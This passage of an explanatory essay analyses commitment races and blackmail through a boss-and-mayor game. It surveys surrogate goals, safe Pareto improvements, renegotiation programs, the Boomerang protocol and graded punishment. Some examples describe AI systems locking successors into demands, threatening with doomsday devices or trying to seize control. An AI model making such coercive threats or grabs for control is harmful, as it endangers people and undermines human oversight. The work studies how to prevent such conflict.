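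For the boss and the mayor, the losses from mistakes are the other way round. A boss loses only 1 by threatening a refuser, while a mayor loses 90 by refusing a committed boss. If bosses therefore make more mistakes, the mayors' convention is in danger, because refusing becomes unprofitable once more than one boss in 19 threatens regardless. The bosses' convention can survive unless more than ten mayors in eleven refuse by mistake.

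### The strength of the two factions

So far, each agent has adapted separately, but agents who share a commitment can also organise. On one view, this determines the outcome. A commitment has influence only if others respond to it, so people can defeat it by not responding. Those committed to carrying out threats and those committed to ignoring them therefore compete for influence. If one side has the more powerful faction, people who join the other will do badly, at least where the first faction is strong. The two sides then compete over how to build and coordinate factions.

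The population model suggests why organising could matter so much to mayors. A mayor who starts refusing alone in a city of committed bosses loses an extra 90 and changes nothing. If all the mayors could commit before the bosses did, they would all be safe. A league of mayors could also change the payoffs. Refusing would become risk-dominant if the league punished bosses enough that they lost more than 180 by carrying out a threat. With the other payoffs unchanged, fining members who paid would have the same effect only if the fine were more than 85, which would leave a member who paid a committed boss almost as badly off as one who refused.

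Bosses could organise with fewer resources, because their faction would only have to give each boss 1 after a failed threat. A boss with this insurance would lose nothing in a clash, so he would have no reason to avoid committing, however many mayors refused. Besides recruiting members, the mayors' league therefore has to stop the bosses from compensating each other or find a punishment that they can't insure against.

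A newcomer has reason to find out which faction is stronger, because a new mayor should probably pay in a city controlled by bosses, and a new boss should probably make no threats in a city where the league of mayors is strong. If strength gave a commitment priority, the side entitled to win would vary from city to city.

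## Can the two sides limit the damage without settling who has priority?

Suppose the boss and the mayor stop arguing about whose commitment should stand and try only to make a clash rarer or less harmful. Both could gain from such an arrangement, since a clash hurts them both. But each will want to know whether the arrangement makes the other side bolder, and a boss who is already committed may be unable to join.

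### A substitute for the secret

The mayor owns a worthless garden gnome. Before any threat arrives, the mayor asks the hypnotist for a suggestion to respond to a threat against the gnome exactly as to a threat of exposure, paying 10 just as often. Exposing the mayor would cost the boss 1, while smashing the gnome would cost 0.9, so the boss threatens the gnome.

| | Boss's average | Mayor's average |
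|---|---|---|
| Threat of exposure, mayor refuses half the time | 9.5 | −55 |
| Threat to the gnome, mayor refuses half the time | 9.55 | −5 |
| Threat of exposure, mayor always refuses | −1 | −100 |
| Threat to the gnome, mayor always refuses | −0.9 | 0 |

If the mayor refuses with probability *r*, the boss gains 0.1*r* from the switch and the mayor gains 100*r*. The switch is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how both sides bargain that leaves neither worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. It is safe because nobody has to guess how often the mayor would have refused.

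The mayor must sometimes pay 10 to save a gnome, absurd as that looks, because if the mayor paid only to protect the secret, the boss would go back to threatening exposure. If the boss doubts that the mayor will pay for the gnome, the substitute threat has to cost the boss even less, to make up for that risk. An agent that can redesign itself or its successor could make the promise to pay believable by really coming to care about the gnome. Protecting the gnome would then be a *surrogate goal*. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and the name to a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann.

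The gnome makes threats only slightly more attractive, since the boss now profits if the mayor pays more than 4.3 percent of the time, down from 4.8 percent. The bigger problem is that the mayor is tempted to refuse more often, because refusing now means losing only a gnome. If the mayor does so, the boss is worse off than before and will ignore the gnome.

One way to limit the damage is to leave the bargaining to representatives who still have a reason to fear a clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. If both demand it with armies, they fight a war worth −3 to each country. The countries could instead tell their representatives to send only political leaders, and reward them as though a clash between leaders were as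 bad as the war. The representatives would then have the same reasons to demand or yield as before, but nobody would die if both demanded the desert. Each country must make its instructions conditional on the other giving the same ones, since an army would defeat a lone leader.

### Two AI systems that each want 60 percent

In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 research agenda, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done so. A promise to back down after discovering a conflict might only invite higher demands.

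The agenda recommends safe Pareto improvements because the systems don't have to agree on a fair division first. Suppose one system insists on half of the influence over a successor's values, while another demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Both could keep their demands but agree that, if neither yields, each will try to seize control without using doomsday devices. They could also simulate a war and accept its result. The agenda mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

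According to the agenda, advanced AI systems will probably use such methods by default, but this isn't certain enough to rely on. Early systems or their developers might make crude commitments that rule the methods out. For instance, a developer might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal.

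### Why would either side agree?

The two sides may not adopt a change even if it benefits everyone. The agenda lists three worries: others who join may bargain harder, others who stay out may bargain harder, and the two sides may insist on different improvements. The third would replace the original dispute with one about which improvement to adopt.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies these incentives using programs that can read each other's code. A *renegotiation program* first computes the outcome if both sides used their ordinary programs. If that outcome is wasteful, and the other side also renegotiates and proposes the same replacement outcome, both carry out the replacement. Otherwise each uses its ordinary program. A player who is certain that nobody will punish renegotiation never expects to do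 worse by adding it.

In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one assistant and 1 to the other, the second reverses these payoffs, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they don't agree, both get 0. When each insists on its favourite slot, their programs can renegotiate to the third. Each assistant then gets 1, the same as if it had given in, so neither gains by provoking a disagreement instead of yielding.

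The paper generalises this. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Under some further assumptions about beliefs, players always have reason to accept a fallback that gives each side at least its worst payoff from any efficient outcome. That worst payoff is 0 for the boss, from making no threat, and −10 for the mayor, from paying. After a clash of commitments, the mayor might therefore give 10 to a charity that neither of them cares about, and the boss would keep the secret.

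For any pair of commitments, this fallback never leaves either side worse off than the original outcome. But it changes which commitments are worth making. A mayor who commits to refusing now risks nothing worse than the cost of paying, and a committed boss risks nothing worse than the payoff of 0 from staying silent, so both may as well commit every time. The next table starts from the mixed equilibrium of the commitment game, in which the two sides clash 4.8 percent of the time.

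| | Boss's average | Mayor's average |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 0.9 | −5.3 |
| Fallback, with both committing as often as before | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Fallback, with both always committing | 0 | −10 |

If the fallback leads both sides to commit every time, both end up worse off than they would be without it. Insurance can similarly make drivers careless enough to cancel out the benefit of being insured.

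The agenda considers two possible safeguards. *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if its counterpart had not joined. *Foreknowledge independence* requires the agent to make the demands it would have made had it known in advance that the counterpart would not join. An agent that demands 60 percent from everyone meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 percent without counting on the fallback. The boss and mayor in the last row of the table have the same problem. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary, and the agenda calls for more precise definitions of both.

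According to the agenda, the main algorithm offers its fallback even to counterparts that renegotiate aggressively, which invites exploitation. Making the offer conditional looks like a simple fix, but it still needs a formal check. The agents must also be able to verify what their counterparts would have done in other circumstances, which is much harder than seeing what they do.

The published proofs assume that both sides choose their programs independently, but a boss who has already broadcast a video is trying to influence the mayor's choice. Unpublished work suggests that the central argument doesn't need this assumption, though the agenda says this needs more careful checking. In any case, if the boss's hypnotic suggestion doesn't allow for renegotiation, the mayor's program can't renegotiate with him, and the two sides will clash as before.

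### Keeping the clash expensive

It may be possible to avoid the waste of a clash without making commitments safer for those who make them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) do this in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* by bringing in an outsider. In their version of Chicken, a crash is worth −9 to each driver. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 3.

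The two drivers write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper instead of driving at each other. They agree beforehand to choose real actions worth 6 in total, whatever they write, and then make payments until each has exactly what the written choices would have given them. If both write "dare", each ends up with −9, and the 24 that a real crash would have destroyed goes to an outsider who bought the right to it beforehand. An outsider who expects each driver to write "dare" one time in six would pay up to 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67, which the drivers split. Writing "dare" is as risky for them as really daring would have been, so the scheme gives them no new reason to do it.

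The boss and the mayor could use this method only if they could turn their losses into money. After a clash, the mayor would have to pay a sum that hurt as much as exposure would have, and few blackmail victims could afford that. The drivers must also have made no other commitments before the sale. Otherwise they could raise the price by first making a crash more likely. A boss who has already made a video violates this condition, and an outsider who has seen the video would know that a clash is more likely.

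Another method improves every outcome by the same rule, so the players' choices stay the same. In one example, each player's payoff moves halfway towards 5, which raises a crash from −9 to −2 and leaves a win at 5. This doesn't work for the boss and the mayor without payments, because "the mayor pays" and "no threat" are both efficient and an improvement can't change either of them. A rescaling that keeps two different payoffs fixed also keeps all the others fixed.

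Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Allowing payments made safe improvements much more common. It also tended to give the players more to disagree about when choosing which improvement to adopt, since payments can move gains from one player to the other.

### Commitments that come back

The Boomerang protocol tries to prevent clashes by delaying commitments. It needs a shared system, perhaps a blockchain or a powerful international body, on which agents find it easier to make credible commitments than elsewhere. It has three basic rules:

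1. A commitment goes on record when its maker publishes it, but becomes binding only after a fixed delay.
2. Before the delay ends, the maker submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and reveals it afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, which discourages leaks.
3. A later commitment may depend on what happens to an earlier one, but an earlier one may not depend on a later one.

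Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken with a delay of one minute. Alice commits to going straight after one second. Bob does the same a second later, before noticing what she has done. Ordinarily they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can submit the decision "withdraw if Alice doesn't". Alice keeps her commitment, so Bob swerves.

A fourth rule lets a later player offer the earlier one a better deal. In the example, Alice gets 10 by going straight and Bob gets −20 by swerving into a shrubbery. Bob could offer to stop, declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1, if she also stops. Alice would get 11 and Bob −1. Rule 4 lets Alice make her decision depend on Bob's newer commitment, so she can accept without trusting him.

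The protocol deliberately leaves one race, the race to publish first. Its other restrictions, such as the fixed delay, are meant to keep new races from replacing the old one. A player might hurry to seal a decision to show that they don't intend to back down, so the protocol may also need an earliest time for sealing. Under the fourth rule, Alice might keep rejecting Bob's offers until it is too late for him to make another, so offers need their own deadline.

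Bob can still choose to go straight no matter what and hope that Alice loses her nerve. Players may also have a trusted go-between bind them to a decision they have already announced, or commit themselves elsewhere. The boss in the video has already committed elsewhere and has nothing to gain by submitting the threat to a system that could cancel it.

The protocol makes threats less risky for bosses who do join. A boss can post a threat against every new mayor and withdraw it if the mayor committed first. The boss then gets 20 from the slower mayors without losing anything to the faster ones. Clashes become rarer, but the protocol protects only the mayors who publish before the boss does.

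### Revealing information on conditions

Some clashes happen because the two sides don't know enough about each other. Sharing what they know could prevent these clashes, but it can be dangerous. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that could avoid a war by proving how strong its army is. The inspectors who confirmed its strength would also discover its weak point, which the other country could then attack. The strong country therefore doesn't disclose its strength, and the two countries go to war.

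DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure depend on the other side's commitments. The strong country would admit inspectors only if its rival were bound to accept a peaceful division and not to exploit the weak point. Otherwise it would reveal nothing and act against the rival. They prove that such conditional commitments can support any achievable outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Because so many outcomes are possible, the result doesn't determine whether the mayor pays or the boss stays silent.

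If the recording of the hypnosis session also contained other secrets, the mayor might use conditional disclosure and show it only to a boss who was bound not to use the other secrets. This would help with a boss who is still deciding whether to make a threat. A boss who committed before the scheme existed will threaten the mayor anyway, so he has no use for the recording.

Disclosure can also lead to more threats. Suppose only one mayor in 30 would pay. A boss who can't tell which one makes no threats, because he needs more than one in 21 to pay. If the refusers can all prove that they would refuse, the boss knows to threaten the mayor who offers no proof. There are no clashes, but a mayor who would otherwise have been left alone loses 10.

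### Making small mistakes cheap

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) proposes that each side choose its commitment without first looking at the other's, and punish an excessive demand only in proportion. Suppose two superintelligences are dividing a pie and each claims 51 percent. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51. As each loses some pie, it destroys a little more of the other's, until both are left with 47 percent and they have wasted 6 percent of the pie instead of all of it.

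The second part of the punishment makes it risky to claim too much. Without it, a player who claimed 70 percent would keep 49 percent against an opponent claiming 51, and would get the full 70 against anyone who claimed only 30. With it, claims of 70 and 51 leave the player with 28 percent and the opponent with 9. Both sides lose more as the overlap between their claims grows. If two systems each demanded 60 percent, as in the research agenda's example, each would keep only 20 percent.

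Slightly greedy demands become more attractive when overlapping claims destroy less of the pie. Suppose your opponent will claim either 49 or 50 percent, and any unclaimed pie goes to waste. If an overlap destroys everything, claiming 51 percent is better than claiming 50 only if you are more than 98 percent sure that your opponent will claim 49. Under the graded rule, you would still get 49 percent after an overlap, so you only need to be more than 50 percent sure.

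The proposal also assumes that agents don't need to hurry. Its author argued that they could think for as long as they liked, provided they committed before simulating each other. In this account, simple agents with fixed demands are no great threat, because a powerful agent can't convincingly turn itself into one before its opponents have chosen their own commitments.

A few days later, the author found what might be a fatal flaw in this argument. An agent could make an exception for opponents that had fixed their demands before realising it would do so. Like the countess's exception for naturally irrational blackmailers, this would avoid fights and, at least in the first round, would not encourage more opponents to commit. So an agent that commits early, without knowing about the exception, may win after all, and the race to commit may return.

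A commenter had defended the familiar view that refusing a rock discourages others from becoming one. The author came to think this might better explain why such races could end fairly. Even a simple agent might be able to imagine some of a more complex opponent's basic reasoning and be influenced by it. By then the author was less certain that the races would end fairly, but still thought the graded rule might keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

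The rule is less useful for blackmail, where the two sides are much more than a few percent apart. The mayor thinks the right payment is nothing, and the boss wants the full amount. A boss who committed long ago can benefit from the exception without joining the scheme, since the mayor will pay if the boss committed without expecting to be paid. The boss in the video doesn't qualify, because he committed expecting the mayor to give in.

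### Leaving room in the commitment

Of these proposals, the gnome requires the least from a boss who is already committed. The boss doesn't have to sign anything, trust the mayor or submit a program. If the hypnotic suggestion was to blackmail the mayor by whatever means was least burdensome to the boss, the boss will choose the gnome. If it was to expose the secret unless the mayor pays, the boss can't switch to the gnome, even though switching would benefit them both.

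The order matters for the mayor too. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making its other bargaining commitments. A mayor who already cares about the gnome will weigh the risk of losing it when deciding how often to refuse. But if the mayor makes that decision before caring about the gnome, knowing that only the gnome will be damaged, the mayor can refuse without fear. The boss then has good reason not to accept the gnome as a substitute.

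A boss who hasn't yet seen the hypnotist could ask for one more clause, allowing a substitute if the boss would lose less by carrying it out and the mayor is no less likely to pay. The boss has a selfish reason to include the clause, because it saves 0.1 whenever the mayor refuses. The clause doesn't reduce the demand or commit the boss to withdrawing it, so it gives the mayor no new reason to hold out.
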